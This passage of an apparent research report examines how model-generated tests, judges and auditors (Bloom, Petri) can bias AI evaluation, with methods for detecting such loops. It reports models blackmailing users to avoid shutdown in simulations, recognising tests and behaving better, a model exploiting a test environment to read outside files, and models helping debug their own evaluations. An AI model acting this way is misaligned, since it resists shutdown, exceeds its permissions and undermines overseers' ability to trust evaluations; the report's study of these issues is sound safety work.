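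Bloom's developers also provide some of the clearest evidence that the model that writes a test affects its content. They had four models write 100 questions each for a test of political bias, and another model sorted the questions by topic, type and political charge. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote many more questions with a Democratic charge than the other models, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative charge. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. A model that showed bias only on charged questions would therefore look fair on GPT-5's test.

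The four models covered political topics fairly evenly, but none wrote many cultural questions. The researchers could see this shared gap only because they had defined three question types themselves, including cultural questions.

The generator's settings also affected the questions. When the team supplied one example question from each side of politics, charged questions became more common on both sides. When the team gave the generator web search and pointed it to the two main US parties' websites, the questions became overwhelmingly neutral and about policy. The effect of the generator's reasoning effort is less clear. Gupta and colleagues describe it as not meaningful in their main text, but they report in their appendix that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

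The rollout model can change the result even when the scenarios stay the same. In one test, Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios for three traits, four rollout models acted them out, and Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations. For one trait, enthusiasm that grows during a conversation, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the original when the other rollout models ran the scenarios, but only 1 point higher when GPT-5 did. A developer who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the altered model barely had the trait.

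Opus 4.1 was the most successful rollout model overall. It also wrote the scenarios and judged the conversations, so some of its success may come from compatibility between the stages.

Rankings were only moderately stable. The team ranked four Claude models by how often they favoured their own work, then repeated the test with different settings. Kendall's W measures how well the resulting orders agree, from near 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. It was 0.66 across different numbers of examples, 0.63 across conversation lengths, and only 0.38 across levels of evaluator reasoning, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Sonnet 4.5 still showed the least bias in nearly every setting. That matches an earlier Anthropic test, although for their main comparison the researchers had supplied Bloom with examples in the same format as that test.

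### Petri's growing library of scenarios

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, explores a model's behaviour more broadly. A person chooses the subject by writing a *seed instruction*, often just a paragraph, and an auditor model turns it into a scenario, filling in most of the details. An example seed in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* tests whether a model flatters a user during a manic episode. The auditor invents the user, writes the target model's instructions, conducts the conversation and can rewind it if the target resists. A judge then scores the conversation on up to 38 dimensions.

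Petri's first release had 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 in January, for a total of 181, covering situations such as collusion between models and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic also has a larger internal collection. Its method summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions.

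A larger library covers more situations, but nobody has a list of all the situations it should cover. The scores also depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose a model deceives users in half of the scenarios that give it an opportunity. If 20 of the 181 seeds provide an opportunity, its overall deception rate is 5.5%, and if 40 do, the rate is 11%. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models instead of relying on absolute scores.

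Even those comparisons can depend on which models the developers used to refine the scenarios. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and rewriting the seeds that don't work. This favours situations that expose failures in the models at hand. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to search for serious misconduct and tailored many details to the models they were working with. They warn that a low rate of misconduct in another model may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario that would expose it.

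Revising a scenario can also change the scores even when the model being tested stays the same. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenario seeds and added a filter to make the conversations more realistic, because models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. With both changes, Claude models mentioned being in a test less often, with a median drop of 47%. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff who read the conversations thought this was probably because the models had missed opportunities for misconduct that were now less obvious. Anthropic could see the effect of the revision because it ran the old and new versions on the same ten models. A developer who tested an old model with the old seeds and a new model with the new ones could mistake the drop in drastic actions for better behaviour.

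Version 3.0 of Petri, which dates to May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), gives models a larger role. It connects Petri to Bloom, and a model can now write both the seeds and the scoring rubric from a description of a behaviour (Meridian Labs, *Petri Bloom*). Users can still edit the scenarios, but if they don't, a form of misconduct that the generator overlooks could be missing from both the scenarios and the rubric.

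### How results return to training

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Testing also takes place during training. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes testing several *snapshots*, copies of the model from different points in training, for dangerous capabilities. Snapshot tests give developers results while they can still change the model, but running them does not establish that the developers changed anything in response.

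In some cases, Anthropic responded to problems that evaluations had found. Lynch and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, and note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in those tests. Anthropic also removed some training on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents after finding that this training had contributed to misconduct in Claude Opus 4.7. The next model, Opus 4.8, did not repeat this misconduct in a simulated retail business, but it made less money.

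Finding a fault and training it away is a normal use of evaluation, but it becomes a problem if the model improves mainly in the situations tested and the developers assume it has improved everywhere. This could happen with Bloom's test of self-preservation, for which Gupta and colleagues used a blackmail conversation as the example. If Anthropic's later training mainly reduced blackmail, the test could overstate the improvement in other kinds of self-preservation. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Lynch and colleagues checked for this.

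The test conversations could also enter training directly. Gupta and colleagues found that newer Claude models often recognised evaluations, and they warn that this could get worse if Bloom material enters future training data. A model might then learn to behave well in scenarios that resemble Bloom's without behaving better elsewhere.

### Models that help to evaluate themselves

The Opus 4.6 system card contains the most direct disclosure. Anthropic used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a model with harmful goals could interfere with the system that measures it, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

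Anthropic judged that this was not a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It gave two reasons: its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals. Critics called this reasoning circular, since the model had helped repair the tests meant to find such evidence. The objection to the second reason is fair, but the first doesn't depend on the tests in the same way. Anthropic added that it was monitoring the risk and developing safeguards.

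A model without harmful goals can still inflate its own evaluation score if it mistakes some of its failures for software faults and "fixes" them. Anthropic doesn't report any such case. Its statement concerns code and analysis and doesn't mention Opus 4.6 choosing the situations in its tests, so it is evidence of self-evaluation but not of selection bias.

Later Claude models have had a larger part in evaluating their successors. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts from its successor, Opus 4.8, for review and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. A version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training was also an investigator in the automated audit, alongside another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's scores might reflect its biases, and tested whether Opus 4.7 gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's.

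This test can detect favouritism towards a name but not habits or mistakes that related models share. Preference leakage suggests that this limitation matters, because a judge can favour a related model without recognising its answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes sections on Claude's review of the alignment assessment and on possible blind spots in the automated audit. It also reports that the training data included synthetic data from other models, but Anthropic doesn't link that data to Bloom, Petri or any other evaluation.

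### Criticisms, replies and safeguards

One outside criticism is that the evaluators are too closely related to the models they evaluate. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, was concerned that Opus 4.6 or other Claude models did so much of the evaluation. The experiments on self-preference and leakage make this a reasonable concern. But they mostly measured which answers a judge preferred, so we can't infer from the size of those effects how much misconduct a Claude auditor would miss in another Claude model.

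Using evaluators from several developers partly addresses these feedback loops. In Petri 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every target, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged the conversations, producing 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, with about equal results, so the Claude model's strong result did not depend on Claude judges alone. But mixing evaluators cannot correct a gap in the seeds.

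Another criticism is that repeated testing can make the final result almost meaningless. After Claude 4's release in 2025, an outside critic objected that Anthropic seemed to run the same tests on many snapshots and adjust training until most of them passed, so the released model would pass because the developers had selected it for that.

Chance alone can make one version of a model look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions each misbehave in 10% of situations, and a developer tests them all on 100 scenarios. If their failures are independent, the best-scoring version will fail in only about 5 scenarios on average. Testing it on new scenarios would reveal its true rate of 10%, but if the same generator writes them, they may again leave out the situations in which the model fails most often.

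Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that the criticism mostly did not describe how they had worked. They said they had varied their tests instead of training against a fixed set, had not tried very hard to improve the assessment results, and had given more weight to tests that had influenced training less. They conceded that the criticism applied to some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, and that they had not kept any tests completely separate until the end. One of them also accepted that varying the tests only moves the problem from individual tests to testing methods, because developers could keep training until their best methods no longer found anything wrong.

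The staff also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model was safe. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't help a reader decide how much a good result means.

Human review is another safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that using current models as auditors imposes "fundamental limits", and recommends reading the conversations as well as tracking the scores. Petri's judge picks out the most concerning conversations for people to read, which makes thousands of them manageable, but people are less likely to see a problem that the judge misses. For Opus 4.6, a separate internal team reviewed the capability findings, and outside experts tested the model and advised on the results.

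Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of the Fable and Mythos 5.1 model itself, but outside evaluators also examined it. Findings from the evaluation organisation METR were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the risk from automated AI research. Another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it as low severity.

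Anthropic has transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of AI developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used Petri to test whether models sabotage AI research. These steps reduce Anthropic's control over the tests. But an outside evaluator who uses Petri's standard seeds and a Claude auditor may repeat the omissions in Anthropic's own tests, so matching results would confirm Anthropic's findings less strongly than a separately designed test could.

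### Documented practice and inferred loops

For Anthropic's evaluations, some links of a feedback loop have documented examples, but they do not add up to one traced loop.

| Link | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| The resource has a selection bias | Generators write political questions with different charges | How Bloom and Petri scenarios differ from real use |
| It reaches a later model | Anthropic tests snapshots and has acted on problems found in evaluations | Which generated scenarios led to which training changes |
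| It shifts the later model's behaviour | Later models do better on some earlier tests | Whether omitted situations improved less, and whether the omission was the cause |
| The later model affects the next resource | Claude models help to audit newer ones | Whether they pass on a bias from earlier evaluations |

Most of the missing details are about training. In its description of the data for Fable and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic doesn't name the models that generated the synthetic part or give its share of the total. In its account of snapshot testing for Opus 4.6, Anthropic doesn't say how many times the results led to a change in training, which evaluation code the model altered, or how staff checked those alterations.

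## Methods for detecting and reducing a loop

The largest gaps in Anthropic's public account are about which model wrote a training resource and which later model used it. Developers can avoid such gaps in their own work by keeping *provenance* records of both. Other methods compare generated resources with one another or with human-made ones.

### Records and overlap checks

A provenance record lists the model, prompt and sources used to produce each resource, who changed it afterwards, and which tests or training runs used it. With this record, a developer can trace a resource to the later models it helped train or test, and can compare resources produced by different models. The record doesn't show whether a resource affected a later model, and it doesn't cover model-written text that a web crawler collects from elsewhere.

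Records can also expose a flaw in a test's design. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) compares models' answers in different languages. Tulu AI wrote the culture questions, Microsoft Copilot wrote the ethics and social questions, and the researchers wrote the health questions. A difference between the culture and ethics results could therefore come from the topic or from the tool that wrote the questions. The researchers disclose this and say they didn't test for it. Separating the two causes would require both tools to write questions on both topics.

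Provenance records seem less established for text than for images. The survey of model-generated data by Zhang and colleagues lists provenance as an audit measure for images and video but not for text. The survey leaves the evaluation of feedback loops to future work.

Without a record of where the data came from, a developer can search for overlap between training data and tests. *SciResearcher* (2026) compared its model-written science questions with three benchmarks and found no near-duplicates. For the conceptual questions, the average similarity to the closest benchmark question was 0.272, about the same as between the benchmarks themselves (0.259). The paper acknowledges that overlap could still exist through web sources or the model's earlier training. The check also can't detect a shared selection bias, because a training set and a test could both neglect ecology without sharing any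 questions.

### A table of generators and targets

To look for self-bias, a developer can have every model take every generator's test. Suppose models X and Y each write one.

| Target model | X's test | Y's test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 |
| Y | 74 | 76 |
| Average | 77 | 73 |

X's test is 4 points easier on average. Subtracting each test's average removes this difference and shows that each model scores 3 points above average on its own test and 3 points below average on the other model's.

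With only two models, the table can't show whose test is biased. The models could be equally good, with each test favouring the model that wrote it. Or Y's test could be fair and Y could really be 6 points better, in which case X's test shifts the comparison 12 points in X's favour. A human-made test would help distinguish these cases, since X and Y would tie in the first and Y would lead by 6 points in the second.

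With more models, a developer can also group the results by company or model family and check whether a test favours models related to the one that generated it. Leaving out one family at a time, as researchers did with search systems, shows how much a ranking depends on each family's contributions. Neither method reveals a topic that every generator neglects.

### Agreement with a human-made test

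A developer can also score a group of models on both a generated test and a human-made one, then calculate the correlation between the scores. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.655 before any correction, which means that scores on one test account for about 43% (0.655²) of the variation in scores on the other.

A good result on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In the experiment by Margalit and colleagues, twelve models scored one another's answers. These scores correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a human-made test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models' scores for their own answers correlated less strongly with accuracy on TruthfulQA (0.54). Margalit and colleagues point out that these results don't validate the scores on the open-ended questions that the models wrote.

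Correlation with a human test also doesn't detect some faults in a generated test. It can stay high when the generated test omits a topic on which the models rank in the usual order, or when every model's score is inflated by the same amount. It also can't reveal a topic that both tests omit.

### Repetition and coverage from round to round

Some checks need only the generated texts. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a version of their translation study under another title, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) define chrF@K, which measures how much a generator's texts overlap in their character sequences. For each text, the researchers average its similarity scores with the K most similar other texts by the same generator, then average the results over all the texts. They used K = 5, and values from 3 to 7 made little difference.

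In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 for similarity in wording to one another but only about 32 for similarity to Gemini's or Claude's. This measure misses topics repeated in different words, which is why R-Zero's repetition penalty missed many repeated problems. The sets compared should also be the same size, because a text in a larger set has more chances of a close match.

A developer can find repeated or missing topics by sorting each round's items into a fixed list of subjects and comparing each subject's share of the items with a reference. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, which labels the subjects of existing tests and measures how many questions in one test have a close match in another. A developer could use the same measurements to compare one round with the next.

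Several rounds give better evidence than one. If a topic makes up 1% of a field, there is a 13% chance that 200 randomly chosen questions will miss it, but only a 0.2% chance that three such sets in a row all will. The method can't detect gaps in subjects that the list omits. The same model should label every round, or a change in labelling could look like a change in coverage.

*League of LLMs* (2025) is a system in which models repeatedly test one another. To prevent repetition, it stores past questions, replaces new ones that are too similar to them, and rotates the topics. The stored questions help prevent repetition but don't direct a generator to neglected subjects. Rotating the topics can do that, but only for topics on the schedule.

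### Recognising generated bibliographies

A classifier may be able to tell whether a model wrote a source list that has no record of its origin. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, used the human and GPT-4o reference lists for the 10,000 papers from Algaba and colleagues' study. They turned each list into a network of works linked by citations and cut the human lists to the same size as GPT-4o's.

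A classifier that used only the structure of the citation network could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from human ones 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With numerical representations of the titles' meaning, accuracy rose to 83%. Neural networks that combined these representations with the citation links reached 93%. GPT-4o's lists therefore resemble human lists in how the works cite one another, but differ in what the works are about. Mobini and colleagues don't identify which differences in meaning distinguish the lists.

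The 83% classifier, trained on GPT-4o's lists, was about 72% accurate on lists by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it hadn't seen. Even an accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when generated lists are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lists are generated, and a classifier correctly labels 93% of each kind. It flags 93 generated lists and 63 human ones, so about 40% of its flags are wrong. At 72% accuracy, about 78% of its flags would be wrong.

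These experiments cover only lists that models wrote from memory, not lists they found by search. The classifier also identifies only a list's author, which doesn't establish whether the list is biased, because both models and people can write balanced or skewed lists.

### Estimating what every list has missed

*Capture-recapture* estimates the size of a whole field from the overlap between incomplete lists. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to 1896, when Petersen devised it to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark.

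Suppose model A lists 200 works, model B lists 150, and 100 works appear on both lists. B found half of A's works. If B was equally likely to find the works that A missed, its 150 works are half of the field:

N = (A's works × B's works) / shared works = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300.

The two lists contain 250 different works, so both models missed an estimated 50. Chapman's formula, a common correction for short lists, adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives an estimated total of 299.5 works.

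If the field has 600 works and both models overlook the same half, the estimate is still 300. It implies that 50 works are missing when 350 are, and the two lists don't reveal the error.

The estimate can also be far too low even when every work has some chance of being listed. Suppose a field has 100 famous works and 500 obscure ones, and each of two models independently lists 90% of the famous works and 10% of the obscure ones. Each list has 140 works, and about 86 appear on both. The estimate is 228 works instead of 600. This error is likely in practice because models list famous works more often.

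Other faults make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to count citations with two programs, one searching for labels and the other for names. Authors need to use only one of the two, so the overlap was too small and the estimate too high. References that a model invents also raise the estimate because they rarely appear on both lists, so a developer should remove them first.

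Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known. An AI agent's actions left traces in two activity logs and in the final state of the system, and faults interrupted both logs at once. With all three records, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded another 23 for technical problems. With only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. The faults had removed the same actions from both logs, much as two models trained on similar text may omit the same works.

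When the method failed, the estimate did not reveal the problem. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Theodoro therefore concludes that people have to check the method's conditions by examining how the records were produced.

For source lists, this means pairing a model's list with one made in a different way, such as by a specialist. A list from a second model that draws on the same database isn't different enough. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) makes the same point about databases of facts, where the method works only if the new sample comes from the real world rather than the existing collection.

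A developer can also report a range instead of one number. In the example, 100 works appear only on A's list and 50 only on B's. The number missing from both is

Γ × (100 × 50) / 100 = 50Γ,

where Γ, the odds ratio, measures how much a work's presence on one list raises its odds of being on the other. If the lists are independent, Γ is 1 and 50 works are missing. In the field of 600 works, Γ is 7. The lists can't reveal the value of Γ, but a range from 1 to 7 would at least make the uncertainty visible.

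*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one model. Researchers repeatedly ask the model for items and use the number that appear only once or twice to estimate how many more it would eventually produce. The estimate shows whether more sampling would help, but it doesn't measure how many items the field contains.

### Combining several generators

Silencer, the method that Yuan and colleagues developed to reduce self-bias, has several models write a test together:

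1. Each generator proposes topics, sees the other generators' proposals and compiles a merged list. It then writes questions from that list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. All the generators answer the question. Its author compares their answers and reasoning with its own answer key and corrects the key if necessary.
4. An algorithm decides how many questions to take from each generator's test.

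The algorithm starts by weighting all tests equally and calculates each model's weighted average score. Each test's new weight is the correlation between the models' scores on that test and their average scores, or almost zero if the correlation is negative. The algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing. It then draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

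The table shows the results for the more elaborate of the two question-writing methods. "Agreement" is the correlation with the human-made test.

| Stage | Self-bias, mathematics | Agreement | Self-bias, language understanding | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests, uncorrected | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Separate tests after steps 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Combined test, equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
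| Combined test, Silencer's weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three tasks and both question-writing methods, average agreement rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The process used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, partly through dilution. A model with an advantage of 0.10 on its own questions and none on the others has an overall advantage of about 0.033 if it wrote a third of the test. Yuan and colleagues measured an advantage of 0.031 with three equally weighted generators and 0.008 with seven. But agreement with the human tests also improved, so the generators' errors must have partly cancelled out too.

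Correcting the answer keys raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, by o3-mini's estimate. Merging the topics by itself reduced self-bias in mathematics only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.118, and it can't add a topic that no generator produces.

The weights can also make a shared bias worse, because they depend on how well each test agrees with the group's average, which may itself be biased. Suppose two of three generators neglect rare topics, and four target models score 80, 75, 70 and 65 on both of those generators' tests. On the third generator's test, which represents the field accurately, the same models score 65, 70, 75 and 80. The average scores are 75, 73, 72 and 70, so the third test has a correlation of −1 with the average. Silencer would then give almost no weight to the only representative test. The example is extreme, but it shows why a majority of generators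 can't serve as an external anchor.

### Filtering for variety

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias by keeping only a generator's most varied texts. From 200 source texts per model, they selected the 50 with the lowest chrF@K similarity to the rest, the 50 with the highest, and 50 at random. An automatic scorer rated the translations. The table gives the average self-bias for translation from Bemba and Aymara into English. A negative number means that the test favours the model that wrote it.

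| Texts selected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

For all three models, the bias was significantly weaker with the most varied texts than with the most similar ones. But without filtering, a developer would get something like the random selection. Compared with that, choosing the most varied texts removed less than a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and Claude had little bias to remove.

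When each model also judged the translations, the filter had a significant effect for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that, for some models, bias in judging may outweigh the effect of the texts. Another model could reword the texts instead, but they warn that this could add the rewriter's own bias. Silencer spreads that risk by choosing the rewriter at random for each question.

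The filter needs no human labels and only about four times as many texts as the final test will contain, but it can't add a topic that is missing from all 200 texts. For questions based on a document, assigning a fixed sentence to each question addresses the generator's choice of topic more directly.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Combining models works best when they fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this using results from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

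Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Better generators may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. The researchers also scored models on a test using a single model's answers as the key. This overrated models weaker than the one supplying the key, because they shared its mistakes, and underrated stronger ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

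When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct answer, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

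Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

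Average correlations can still understate how often all the models in a group fail together. When every model is wrong, no vote or rule for choosing among their answers can produce the right one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs, though the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. The rate was higher for code (7.9%) and for science questions without answer options (12.7%).

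Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using classifiers applied to the internal activity of 15 open models. With those classifiers, pairing models from different families reduced the rate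 of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second model to check answer keys should therefore give at least as much weight to its accuracy as to who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give both models two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent. When the models judged the claims in writing, the check caught 30% to 78% of their shared errors, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

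A model's confidence may not reveal errors that it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and the GPT and Claude models were generally confident in the wrong answers they shared.

These studies measure wrong answers, but selection bias depends on which topics models choose, and the evidence on that is more mixed. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) had models write questions that should be answerable from a structured description of a subject. In one subject, 56.2% of the questions by Gemini and GPT overlapped in meaning, but in others the models' questions hardly overlapped.

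*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often write strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original study compared these with responses to unrelated requests, which would naturally be less alike. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, 20% to 32% passed the original similarity threshold. Responses in the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so the criticism weakens the finding but doesn't refute it. Developers should measure the overlap between models in their own subject before relying on a second generator.

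### Fresh external anchors

If all the available models omit a topic, material on it has to come from outside the loop. One option is a test that people write on topics drawn from real cases. Developers keep the test out of training and don't use it to choose between model versions. They need to replace it from time to time in case the questions leak.

Another method is to have people check a random sample of a judge's decisions. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each combination of judge and target model, because a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. Suppose a judge gives model P 80% and model Q 78%, and human checks show that it overrated P by 6 points and Q by 1. The corrected scores are 74% and 77%, which reverses the order. If the judge is wrong about one answer in ten, the difference between the corrected scores has a standard error of about 3 points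 with 200 checks per model, so confirming this reversal would take more checks.

Model judges can only partly replace human labeling. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

An anchor also needs enough questions on rare topics. In a 200-question test, a topic with a 5% share has ten questions, so a fall from six correct answers to four could easily be due to chance. An anchor is outside the loop only if people write it independently of the models. If they ask a model for ideas, they may repeat the omissions they are trying to find.

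### Establishing cause

Even a complete record and a growing bias don't prove that one model's output caused the next model's bias. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, faced the same problem with systems whose predictions can affect the data behind their later predictions. Successive predictions are almost always correlated, with or without feedback. Their solution is to add a small random change to each published prediction and check whether later predictions follow it. Because the changes are random, any such relationship must come from feedback, even if nobody knows the route. The strength of the feedback is

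β = covariance(later prediction, random change) / variance(random change).

A developer could adapt this to question sets by randomly raising or lowering each topic's share before using the set for training. Suppose the changes are typically 10% of a topic's usual share, and the shares in the next generator's questions vary by 20% for other reasons. With 400 topics, the standard error of β is roughly (20/10)/√400, or 0.1. If the next generator reproduces 30% of each change, β is 0.3 and the effect should be detectable. Larger changes would make the measurement more precise but would also make the published output worse, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes of the original method.

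A controlled experiment could track a bias over several rounds by varying only the generator. It would use the same cycle of training and rewriting as the earlier clinic-question experiment, but start with question sets from two generators that have different topic preferences. People who don't know where a set came from would sort its questions by topic, and researchers would also evaluate every model on a human-made test kept outside the loop.

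Suppose 60% of generator A's medical questions and 20% of generator B's concern the heart, and one model is trained on each set. If 32% of the first model's medical questions and 24% of the second's concern the heart, the difference has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 8, one-fifth of its original size. If the next round also preserves one-fifth of the difference, it falls to 1.6 points. A difference that grew from round to round would show that training amplifies the original preference.

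Comparing the two chains can't reveal a bias they share. If both settled at 28% heart questions when heart problems are only 10% of a clinic's cases, the generators would no longer differ, but both chains would have an 18-point bias. Comparing the questions with the clinic's records would reveal this bias, and the human-made test would show whether the models had become worse at topics underrepresented in both chains.

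## What a model-produced overview can and cannot say about a field

A research field has no complete register of its contents, so an overview of it cannot be checked the way a clinic can check a generated test against its own records. The person or model writing the overview has to decide where the field ends, how to divide it, how much room each part gets, which languages and dates to cover, and what counts as a source. These decisions, which readers seldom see, affect every question set or reading list that people later build from the overview.

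### Boundaries, dates, languages and sources

One word in a title can determine whether an overview counts a paper as part of a field. *GUEST* (2026) searched for guidelines on using generative AI in literature reviews. Its first search found a relevant paper but excluded it because the title contained "recommendations" instead of "guidelines" or "guidance". The paper was included only after a second search accepted all three words.

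Differences in search dates and sources can also look like disagreements about relevance. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated system that repeated a human meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The system included five of the seven studies in the human version and added three others. One of the three came out after the human search had ended, and another was a preprint on a website that the human reviewers hadn't searched.

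The language of the prompt can have a larger effect. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, had GPT-4.1-mini list facts about ancient Babylon, then asked it about every new name in its answers until no new names appeared. The process collected about 1,670 names in English, 412 in Turkish and 6,016 in Russian. In Italian, German and French it never finished, because the model kept inventing slight variations on earlier names. Between two English runs, 58% of the names had a close match, compared with 28% between runs in different languages after machine translation, which adds some errors.

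The choice of sources can change when a model rewrites an encyclopedia. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, includes many Wikipedia articles rewritten by xAI's model, Grok. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia relied less on academic sources than Wikipedia in every subject area. In science and technology, 19% of Grokipedia's citations were to corporate or commercial sources, compared with 11% of Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that some Grokipedia articles cite conversations with the Grok chatbot, which means a model's output had already become a source for a later model-written resource.

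### How the division alone changes a test

Suppose a team wants 120 questions on honeybee health and has a generator write an equal number for each part of the field, as Yuan and colleagues did for each sub-topic. One overview divides the field into three parts. Another splits the first of these into mites, viruses, bacteria and fungi, for a total of six parts.

| Subject | Questions with three parts | Questions with six parts |
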